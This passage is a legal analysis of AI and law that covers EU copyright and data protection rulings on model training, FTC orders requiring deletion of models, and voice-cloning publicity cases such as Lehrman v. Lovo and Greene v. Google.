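Google replied that copyright consists of separate rights, which courts must analyse separately. Copying a book, for example, is a separate act from distributing the copy. Google cited *Austro-Mechana*, a case about cloud storage, and Szpunar answered that the case concerned private copying. He instead compared the situation to one where someone copies a book without permission in one country and distributes it in another.

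Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, objects that training makes a model, which contains no copies as such. He prefers to compare it to a person who reads a copy in one country, then travels to another and recites or summarises it. He fears that if the law treated training and output as one act, courts could treat any use of a model as a continuation of its training, even when the answer reproduces nothing that the law protects. He co-wrote a Google-funded study of the case, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), but the funding does not itself make his argument wrong.

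Guadamuz's claim that a model contains no copies is too broad. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and in such cases Szpunar's comparison with a pirated book is fairly good. Guadamuz's argument is much stronger for retrieval, where, as he points out, the answer may have no connection with the training data. Gemini can summarise an article published after its training ended. Training is still a but-for cause of the summary, because an untrained model could not write Hungarian. But it is equally a cause of every other answer, so that causal link doesn't help a judge decide whether this summary copied the article.

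In his Opinion, Szpunar treats the reach of EU law over training abroad as a separate question, and he relies on the difference between training and retrieval when he calls two of the Hungarian court's questions hypothetical. That seems right for this case. A case would be harder if a developer trained a model in California and the model then reproduced a memorised work for a user in Budapest.

The European Copyright Society, a group of independent copyright scholars, had asked for the same separation in its comment on the case. It complained that the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines, and mixed questions about training with questions about answers. It advised the judges to take the two questions about answers together, as Szpunar later did, and to be cautious about everything else. It warned that a rash ruling could push Europe towards paying for licences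 and renting AI services from foreign multinationals, without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

Szpunar was less cautious than the Society. A member of the committee that drafted the Society's comment notes on Kluwer Copyright Blog that the Society did not propose anything like Szpunar's test of whether an answer replaces the article. That test is useful guidance for chatbot providers, but he based it on a case with one example, which probably fails the test, and a referring court that he called "evidently lost in the AI landscape". The judges could adopt the distinction between facts and expression and leave the details for a better-documented case. Hungarian courts have already referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*.

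## The European data protection opinion and US deletion orders: does unlawfully used personal data make the model unlawful?

Copyright cases depend on whether a developer copied something and whether an exception covers the copying. Data protection law first determines whether the developer may use the information at all. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, anyone who collects, stores or otherwise uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. AI developers can hardly ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so they mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows a use that the company needs unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh that need.

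A developer might scrape a patients' forum where a nurse wrote about her depression under her own name fifteen years ago. If the developer had no legal basis for using her posts, it broke the law, even if she lost no sales and the model never mentions her. The origin link is the idea that this breach could make the finished model unlawful too. For European regulators, whether it does depends largely on whether the model still holds data about her. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models regardless of whether the models still held personal data.

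### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a model that holds no personal data falls outside it. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The Board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as numbers from which someone can recover it, so regulators have to examine each model. Although the opinion is not a statute, the Board expects national regulators to take "utmost account" of it.

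The Board considers a model anonymous only if people are unlikely to obtain personal data about those in the training data, either by extracting it directly from the model or by typing queries, on purpose or by accident. The Board accepts that the risk will never be zero, but requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the data, taking account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

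A low average risk does not meet that standard. Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages about 50 million people, and the model memorises the home address of one person in a million. A person picked at random faces almost no risk, but the model holds fifty addresses, and it is not anonymous if somebody can extract them with reasonable effort.

What counts as reasonable depends on the cost, the time, the available technology and who has access. A model that only a company's employees can use might pass the test, while the same model might fail if anyone could download it. Cost also matters differently here than in copyright. Few readers would pay $120 to get a novel out of a chatbot, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but a stalker might consider that a low price for somebody's address.

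The developer also has to prove that its model is anonymous. GEMA won in Munich by extracting the lyrics itself, but a privacy regulator need not extract anything. The developer has to document how it chose and filtered its data, how it trained the model and how the model stood up to attacks. The Board considers that a regulator may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance, if it cannot confirm from this documentation that the measures worked. This burden is hard to meet because, as the Board notes, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Few models trained on large parts of the web are likely to qualify as anonymous.

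A model built to supply personal data about people whose data was used to train it cannot qualify as anonymous. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate her voice.

### After unlawful training

The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no legal basis for the training. The Board distinguished three scenarios.

| Scenario | Result |
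|---|---|
| The model still holds personal data, and the developer runs it | Regulators decide case by case. The unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. |
| The model still holds personal data, and another company runs it | Regulators decide case by case, and consider whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained the model. |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | The unlawful training does not affect the later use. |

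Suppose the company that scraped the patients' forum runs its own chatbot and relies on legitimate interest for that as well. A regulator would weigh the company's interest against the nurse's, and the unlawful scraping would count against the company, partly because she had no reason to expect the later use. If the regulator orders the company to delete her data, it can't keep using that data in the chatbot.

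A hospital that buys the model is in a better position if it checked where the data came from. It cannot claim ignorance if a court or regulator has already ruled against the developer. The Board expects more thorough checks where the use is riskier for the people whose data was used. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with privacy law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

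In the third scenario, unlawful use of personal data in training does not make running the model unlawful under the GDPR, because the GDPR does not apply to running it once the developer has demonstrated that this involves no personal data. This gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their models, which helps the nurse, but it also lets a company keep a product that it could not lawfully have made.

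Regulators can still fine the company for the training itself, make it erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. Before ordering full erasure, they may consider whether retraining would fix the breach. The Board also mentions a stricter Italian rule that bars any use of data processed in breach of privacy law. Read broadly, that rule might apply to a model even after its developer had made it anonymous.

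### Does a language model hold personal data?

Five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models hold no personal data. The software breaks a name into tokens, often just fragments of it, and training turns these into numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another across the training data. On this view, the model contains no entry for the nurse. A chatbot that states a true fact about her may have done so by chance, and extraction attacks generally require more effort than the law has to take into account.

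On this view, the nurse can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model itself. A company may also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully, although the developer remains responsible for the training. Hamburg thus treats every language model the way the Board treats one whose developer has proved it anonymous.

The argument that a model contains only fragments, not personal data, is weak. The characters in a telephone directory do not individually refer to anyone either, and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced a 304-page novel from the same kind of fragments. The objection that a model might output personal data by chance is better, but a control can test for this. If a stranger's phone number has seven unpredictable digits, a model that has never seen it will guess it about once in ten million attempts.

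Hamburg is probably right about most people, since models memorise little of most texts, and a person who appears on one obscure page may have left no recoverable trace in the model. The Board's case-by-case approach is much more work for everyone involved, but it better fits the extraction experiments, which found large differences between models and between texts.

A third view is that the answer depends on who has the model. The Court of Justice has moved towards this "relative" approach for other kinds of data. *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned an EU body that winds up failing banks. The body had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte while keeping the key to the codes. The Court held that such comments can be personal data for whoever holds the key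 but not necessarily for the recipient.

For AI, this could mean that Llama's weights contain personal data when Meta or a skilled researcher has them, but not when a dentist runs the model on a laptop to write appointment letters. The dentist would then not need to worry about how Meta trained it. But the comparison with Deloitte is imperfect, because Deloitte had the comments without the names, whereas a memorised passage may contain both the name and the facts, and the dentist lacks only the skill to extract them. Extraction methods keep improving, and anyone can look them up.

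The relative view also does little to help developers who publish their weights, because some of the people who download them will know how to extract data. The Board, which wrote before the judgment, considers what the company itself could do and what "another person" could do, including people who were never supposed to have the model. This makes it harder for the dentist to rely on the relative view.

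### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR on both points as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This would write the relative view into the GDPR and resolve the dentist's concern. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train AI systems.

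EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the new definition, arguing that the judgment behind it concerned a very specific situation and cannot support a general rule. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor also objected, and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped it. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that governments had opposed the definition since February 2026.

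In February, several governments still had reservations about the AI provisions, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026). In April they explicitly opposed Article 88c, the training provision, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. But on 21 October the Council announced an agreed position, set out in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored a version of the article as Article 88bis.

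The Austrian campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says the new text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, which its founder Max Schrems calls "digital expropriation". On noyb's reading, companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against the nurse's. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports instead that companies could train on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, that the existing Article 6 would remain the legal basis, and that people would keep a right to object. Article 6 includes the weighing of interests, so noyb's reading looks too strong, although "in the context of AI" is a loose phrase for a statute.

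Noyb and Rudl also seem to disagree about Germany. Noyb says Germany supported the change, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both could be true if Germany supported the AI article but opposed other parts of the package, such as the rules on cookies.

None of this is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. The two institutions can negotiate only after that.

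If the Council's text became law, the nurse would find it much harder to argue that the training was unlawful, and the origin link would have little left to apply to. She could still object, but ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right "largely theoretical" once a developer has trained on her data, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the change, recommends that the Council go further. It proposes adopting Article 88c together with an exception for sensitive data that turns up in training data incidentally, such as the nurse's posts about depression.

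### False statements that no training document contains

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had committed no such crimes, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on his behalf.

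Presumably no document in the training data contained any of this about him. The model put a few true details into a kind of story common in newspapers. The storage link doesn't help him because there is no passage to extract. The origin link doesn't either, since a model trained entirely on lawfully collected text could have invented the same crime.

The complaint relies instead on the GDPR's accuracy principle. Personal data must be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. An answer about a named man is information relating to him, wherever it came from. The EDPB recognises in its opinion that a model may produce inaccurate personal data through statistical inference. The man therefore has to prove only that ChatGPT produced a false statement about him.

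OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The Board's ChatGPT taskforce said in its May 2024 report that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. OpenAI's best argument is probably that nobody can check every possible answer in advance, so a strict rule would ban chatbots. The principle's words "every reasonable step" leave room for a compromise that requires a company to correct falsehoods once it knows about them and take sensible precautions against the rest.

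Correcting a model's false output about a person can be difficult. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about him, which would have hidden accurate information as well. In the Norwegian case, the false story stopped appearing after ChatGPT began to search the web for information about people, but noyb feared that the story might still be in the model. Technically, it may never have been there in any definite sense, since it was one likely continuation among many, and the model might have generated a different accusation the next day.

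The Austrian regulator passed the complaint it had received on to Ireland. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had also complained in Poland about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented. As of March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found only one final European decision about the period when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, an Italian one that a court had just annulled.

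### Italy's fine and the Rome ruling

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training its models, but it did not order OpenAI to delete a model.

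OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, and on 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled it on the first. Her judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), is about which regulator had the power to decide. When a company has a main office in the EU, that country's regulator leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act on its own. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

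The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it had sent Ireland the file on those that were continuing. Colla rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the Board that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first one has already made its final decision. She added that the distinction would require a judge to examine the merits, to decide whether a breach had ended, before knowing who was allowed to examine them.

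That worry applies to AI training. If the weights still hold personal data, one can argue that training without a legal basis is a breach that continues for as long as the company keeps the model, but if they don't, the breach ended with the training. Whether the weights hold personal data could therefore have decided which country was in charge.

Colla did not consider the other nine grounds, so whether the Garante was right about the training remains undecided. PPC Land (2026) notes that these questions now fall to Ireland, at least in principle. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts this. Ireland's power comes from the Dublin office, which was not yet the company's main establishment in the EU when the conduct took place, so possibly no regulator can punish that conduct. The article imagines the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators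 are investigating, opening an EU office a month before the first fine and escaping every fine. The 2019 opinion suggests that the new lead regulator takes over the old case, which would prevent this, but no court has yet decided whether that applies to conduct that ended before the main establishment existed. The Garante says it has "temporarily removed" the decision from its website.

Regulators have had more success without fines. The Italian ban led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, add an opt-out from training and introduce age checks within weeks. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year, and went to court to make X stop using European users' posts to train its chatbot Grok. These measures changed what the companies did next but did not remove what earlier models had already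 learned.

### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but it applies the origin link most directly. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it enforces a separate law on children's data. In several settlements, it has made companies delete both the data they wrongly obtained and the models they built with it.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, although for most users it was already on and they could not turn it off. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets and used some of the combined data to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The 2021 order required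 Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

Because of those five words, the FTC did not have to show that a user's face was recoverable from the model, that the model had harmed her or that her photos had improved it. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and complained that the FTC had let earlier offenders keep algorithms that owed much of their value to data those companies should not have had.

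In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models built in whole or in part with that data.

The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 is a less clear example because the FTC's main complaint was about what the company's face recognition system did to shoppers. The pharmacy chain had used the system to spot suspected shoplifters. It produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers around, searched them or accused them in front of others. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and it may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC would have had a case even if Rite Aid had collected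 every image properly.

All of these companies settled, so no judge has had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused.

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that deletion can be grossly disproportionate, because it destroys a model even if wrongly obtained data played only a small part in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a face-recognition model on 10 million photos, of which 50,000 came from users it had deceived. The model is worth $40 million and would have been worth $39.8 million without those photos. A deletion order would cost the company a $40 million product for a deception that gained it $200,000.

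Defenders of deletion reply that a penalty equal to the gain won't deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. If the company has a one in ten chance of getting caught, it expects to lose $20,000 for a gain of $200,000. The penalty would have to be at least $2 million to make the deception unprofitable. Deletion also usually costs the company less than the model is worth, because it can train a new one on the other 9.95 million photos. If retraining costs $3 million, deletion is roughly the right size of penalty.

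But this is partly luck, because the cost of deletion depends on how expensive the model was to train, not on how much the company gained or how likely the FTC was to catch it. If the same 50,000 photos had gone into a general-purpose model that cost $300 million to train, deletion would cost 150 times the penalty needed. For a small model that costs $10,000 to retrain, deletion would be far too small a penalty, and the FTC would need a fine as well.

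The better argument for the "in part" rule is that a regulator could hardly show how much the 50,000 photos contributed, for the same reason that a novelist can hardly show what her book added to a model. One answer is to make the company prove that the contribution was small or that a cheaper remedy would work. It can fairly be asked to do so because it broke the rules and has the data and the weights. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how culpable the company was, how the hardships compare and whether a narrower remedy exists. The Board's list for European regulators is similar, and includes the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

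These orders have applied to fairly small, specialised models. By the end of 2025 the FTC had not used the remedy against the developer of a large language model, and the political climate had turned against such orders. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote product reviews. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, and a commission that found even that order too burdensome seems unlikely to order the destruction of a leading chatbot.

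Private claimants have asked for deletion too. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not its models. The wording that the FTC used for Everalbum would also have required Anthropic to destroy any model it had trained even partly on those files.

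## Lehrman v. Lovo: cloned voices and the right of publicity

The FTC made companies delete models because of how the companies had obtained their data, regardless of what the models produced. The right of publicity, by contrast, depends on the output. It is a person's right to control the commercial use of her name, face or voice, and in the United States it comes from state law. A judge asks whether people would recognise her in what the defendant made. The defendant can be liable without having used any recording or photograph of her, so in principle she need not prove anything about training data.

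### The hired singer

The leading American case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but she declined. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. A federal appeals court held that Midler could sue under California law, and a jury later awarded her $400,000.

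Midler had no copyright claim, because US copyright law lets performers imitate a recording as closely as they like. The court considered a voice "more personal than any work of authorship" and protected it separately. But it protected only distinctive, widely known voices against deliberate imitation to sell something.

The backing singer performed all the vocals in the commercial. Midler won because the voice resembled hers and the imitation was deliberate. Her recordings influenced the sound of the commercial only in that the backing singer had studied one of them.

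### Two jobs on Fiverr

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. According to Judge Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), a user of the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired Lehrman in May 2020 to read scripts for $1,200. Lehrman asked what the recordings were for, and the user promised they were only for internal, academic research. Sage had earlier sold recordings for $400 to a buyer who told her they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would be used only internally. Both buyers turned out to be working for Lovo, which sells a text-to-speech service called Genny.

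In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrated partly in what seemed to be Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but said that it had permission and that sales were negligible. Lehrman and Sage could therefore identify the recordings used to make the cloned voices, whereas hardly any novelist suing over a language model can identify the training data behind a particular output.

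Oetken ruled in July 2025 on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the claimants' allegations are true and decides only which claims may continue.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| New York's likeness statute | Continues |
| Federal trade mark law | Dismissed |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording to investors | Continues |
| Copyright: training Genny on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
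| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed |
| Breach of the Fiverr agreements | Continues |

New York's statute forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the older sections did not cover replicas of the living, because in 2021 the legislature had added a rule on "digital replicas" of dead people. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait, so the legislature did not need to say so again. In his view the statute protects a person's identity, whether a human or a program produces the voice. The actors had statements from people in their industry who recognised the clones, and Lovo itself had advertised its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from real ones. Selling the clones under invented names did not defeat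 the actors' claim.

Trade mark law protects signs that tell customers who is behind a product. Oetken accepted that a voice can be such a sign, but Lehrman's clients were paying for the voice itself. Oetken relied on a case about a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth, where the court held that the pictures showed what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

Sage's claim over the investor presentation was simple because Lovo had played part of her actual recording beside the clone. The training claim failed because the complaint said that Lovo had used the recordings to train Genny but never explained what training was, so Oetken could not tell which of the actors' exclusive rights Lovo might have infringed. The actors amended the complaint, and Lovo asked him to dismiss the amended version in September 2025. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion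 to Dismiss* (2025) completed the written arguments at the end of October.

### Why the clone was not a copy

Under the statute, copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds in it, not an independent recording of other sounds, even if they imitate the originals. Oetken applied this rule to the clones because nobody alleged that Genny had reproduced the Fiverr recordings themselves.

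Suppose Lehrman recorded the sentence "The museum opens at nine", and a Lovo customer makes Kyle Snow say "Your parcel has arrived". The second clip contains no recorded sound from the first, so it does not copy it. But if Lehrman's sister heard it on the phone, she may well think he recorded it for a courier. Copyright protects a single performance, while the likeness statute protects the voice she recognised, which is common to all his performances. Improving the clone therefore strengthens his publicity claim but not his copyright claim, unless Genny begins to output the original recordings.

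The source of the data also mattered little to the publicity claim in Oetken's ruling. Lovo's admission made the case easier because it ruled out coincidence as an explanation for the likeness. But the statute required Lehrman to show that Lovo had used his voice commercially without written consent, and his evidence of that was mostly about what listeners heard.

This division between a voice and a recording can produce odd results. In *Laws v. Sony*, a singer brought a publicity claim over a licensed sample of her own record. A federal appeals court held that copyright law displaced the claim because it was entirely about the use of that recording. She might have had a stronger claim against a company that hired someone to imitate her.

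### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

David Greene, a former presenter on National Public Radio, has a harder case because Google denies using his voice. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. Friends asked Greene whether he had licensed his voice for the male host, and according to TheWrap he recognised his own verbal tics in it. Greene's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, makes four claims under California law. It alleges that Google trained the product on copies of his voice, and that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, whatever technical means it used. Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor whom it paid.

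The evidence about training is thin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the suit offers no proof beyond an analysis by an unnamed forensic firm, and Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* gives the firm's confidence as 53–60%. If that is a probability, it is little better than a coin toss. It is also hard to interpret without controls, such as the same test run on a dozen other public radio presenters and on the actor. If several of them also scored 55%, the result would mean only that NotebookLM's host talks like someone on public radio.

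Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was about the copying of his broadcasts and was therefore a copyright case. That would have helped Google, because copyright law permits imitation. In July, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court. He held in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene's claims concerned the product's output, and that any copying was merely how Google had allegedly taken his voice. Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitating voices in general, and that Greene's claims were just like Midler's "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

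Breyer also warned that copyright law would displace part of Greene's unfair competition claim if Greene were objecting to the copying itself. That could be a problem for other claimants. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) describes suits by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI. Those claims depend on what went into the system, so Breyer's reasoning about outputs helps these claimants less.

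Greene's case is going ahead in California. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a complaint would fail even if all the facts it alleges were true. No court has decided whether Google's AI voice sounds like Greene or how Google made it.

### If the voice belongs to someone else

Even if Google is telling the truth about the actor, Greene can still rely on *Midler*, where the voice also belonged to someone else, who had fully consented to its use. Paying the actor is therefore no defence in itself. If it were, any company could hire a mimic, train a model on the mimic's voice and sell the imitation without paying the famous person.

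Google replies that Ford's agency set out to imitate Midler. An actor who happens to sound like Greene has as much right to sell his voice as Greene has, and Google has as much right to buy it. The wording of California's publicity statute, the basis of Greene's first claim, also helps Google. The *Midler* court rejected Midler's claim under that statute because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's, and she won under the judge-made rule instead. Vondran (2026) adds in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* that the statute requires a "knowing" use, which Google will probably deny.

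A similar voice alone is therefore probably not enough for liability in California. If the actor naturally sounds like Greene and nobody at Google had Greene in mind, Greene should lose, even if his friends cannot tell the two voices apart. If Google's staff told the actor to sound like Greene, or chose him at an audition because he did, Greene has a good claim even if Google did not train the model on any of his broadcasts.

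Training data would then matter as evidence. If Google's records showed that engineers had fine-tuned the voice on Greene's programmes, a jury would hardly believe the likeness was accidental. The records would serve the same purpose as proof of access in a copyright case. An earlier request to the person imitated could also suggest that a likeness was deliberate. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice that the actor Scarlett Johansson had called "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI said the voice was another actor's, but it had earlier asked Johansson to provide one, much as Ford's agency had asked Midler. Breyer's order mentions no such request to Greene, who may have to find his evidence in Google's internal documents.

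A Japanese court has also linked the right to intent. The actor Kenjiro Tsuda complained about a TikTok account that had used an AI voice like his in more than 180 videos. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that the defence argued the voice only sounded like Tsuda's. In September the court held that publicity rights protect voices, and that unauthorised use infringes them when it is obviously intended to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. But it dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the court left open whether anyone had infringed his own rights.

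A Massachusetts case may soon raise the question of whether a developer can avoid such claims by licensing its training data. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed class action by Isbell and other musicians against the song generator Suno. According to The Tokyo Ticker, they say that users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke the artist. Suno answers that the prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, and that nobody owns a style. The musicians have extended the claim to Suno's latest model, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music.

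If that is true, it is a good answer to a copyright claim over training but a poor one to a publicity claim, because a record company that licenses its recordings does not necessarily have the right to license the singer's identity. On 25 November the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had replaced the complaint Suno had challenged, so the merits remain undecided.

### Laws aimed at the tool

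Most publicity law applies to whoever uses the voice, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also applies to whoever supplies the software. Its definition of a voice includes a simulation that listeners can readily identify with a particular person, so a hired mimic's imitation would count. The Act makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. Criminal law uses the same purpose link against tools adapted to make images of child abuse.

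The Act does not require proof of what the tool's maker trained it on. Lovo could argue that Genny's main purpose is to make voice-overs in thousands of voices, only two of which were at issue. Lehrman could answer that the Kyle Snow voice is itself a tool, and that it only imitates him. His argument is good if Lovo distributes the voice separately, and weaker if customers can only use it as one option in a larger service. A model that a fan has fine-tuned on 200 clips of one singer is a much easier case, and the clips would be strong evidence of its purpose. But the fan would be equally liable if the clips were of an impressionist imitating the singer.

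The NO FAKES bill would create a similar rule for the whole United States. The version introduced in April 2025 covers realistic computer-generated replicas of a person's voice or appearance. It would make suppliers liable for products that are designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. Liability would not depend on training data either. The rule on products would probably not cover a general-purpose model that can imitate thousands of singers on request, but a person who published one of the imitations could still be liable. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

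Denmark's proposal, which its government published in draft in July 2025, would prohibit making realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. It would not regulate the tools used to make them. The right would apply to everyone, famous or not. Although the rule would be part of the Copyright Act, a claimant would not have to show that anyone had copied anything, but would have to show that the imitation was digitally generated. The draft, like NO FAKES, would therefore not cover an imitation by a human singer, such as the one in Ford's commercial.

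### Chance likeness and parody

Many people sound alike, so a right against vocal resemblance could let a famous person stop others from using their own voices. Oetken raised this problem when he rejected the trade mark claim, giving the example of a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman or Sage. Because trade mark law does not require intent, Lehrman and Sage's theory would have let them sue the newcomer for working in his natural voice.

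AI makes coincidental resemblances more common because one company can release so many voices. Suppose, to use invented figures, that listeners would recognise 500 male broadcasters, and that a male voice has a one in 2,000 chance of being mistaken for any particular one of them. A company that releases one male voice has about a one in five chance of matching at least one broadcaster. A company that releases 1,000 should expect about 250 matches, even if it imitated nobody. A broadcaster who knows only about his own match will naturally think that a one in 2,000 chance is too unlikely to be luck.

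These figures favour Google somewhat, but they leave out the designers' choices. A company that wants a friendly podcast host will look for someone who sounds like a public radio presenter, which makes a match with Greene more likely even if the company isn't trying to imitate him. It is hard to say whether deliberately imitating a type of voice also counts as imitating its best-known example, and *Midler* does not answer that question because Ford's agency wanted one particular singer.

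The usual reply to the objection is that resemblance is necessary but not sufficient for liability. *Midler* required deliberate imitation, California's statute requires knowledge, and the Tokyo court required an obvious intention to profit. Oetken likewise distinguished pretending to be Woody Allen from merely looking like him while doing the same work. This protects an actor who happens to sound like the claimant, but it makes the right harder to enforce, because the claimant must prove what the company intended and the company holds the records. One compromise would be to presume imitation once listeners consistently identify the voice as the claimant's, and let the company rebut this by showing how it made the voice. A company that hired an actor could easily do so with the actor's contract, the instructions it gave him and the recordings.

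Parody is more difficult because the parodist intends the likeness. A comedian who clones a senator's voice to mock a speech needs the audience to recognise the senator. New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, though Lovo did not raise that defence. The ELVIS Act, NO FAKES and the Danish draft make exceptions for satire or parody, but the Danish exception does not cover imitations that amount to seriously harmful misinformation.

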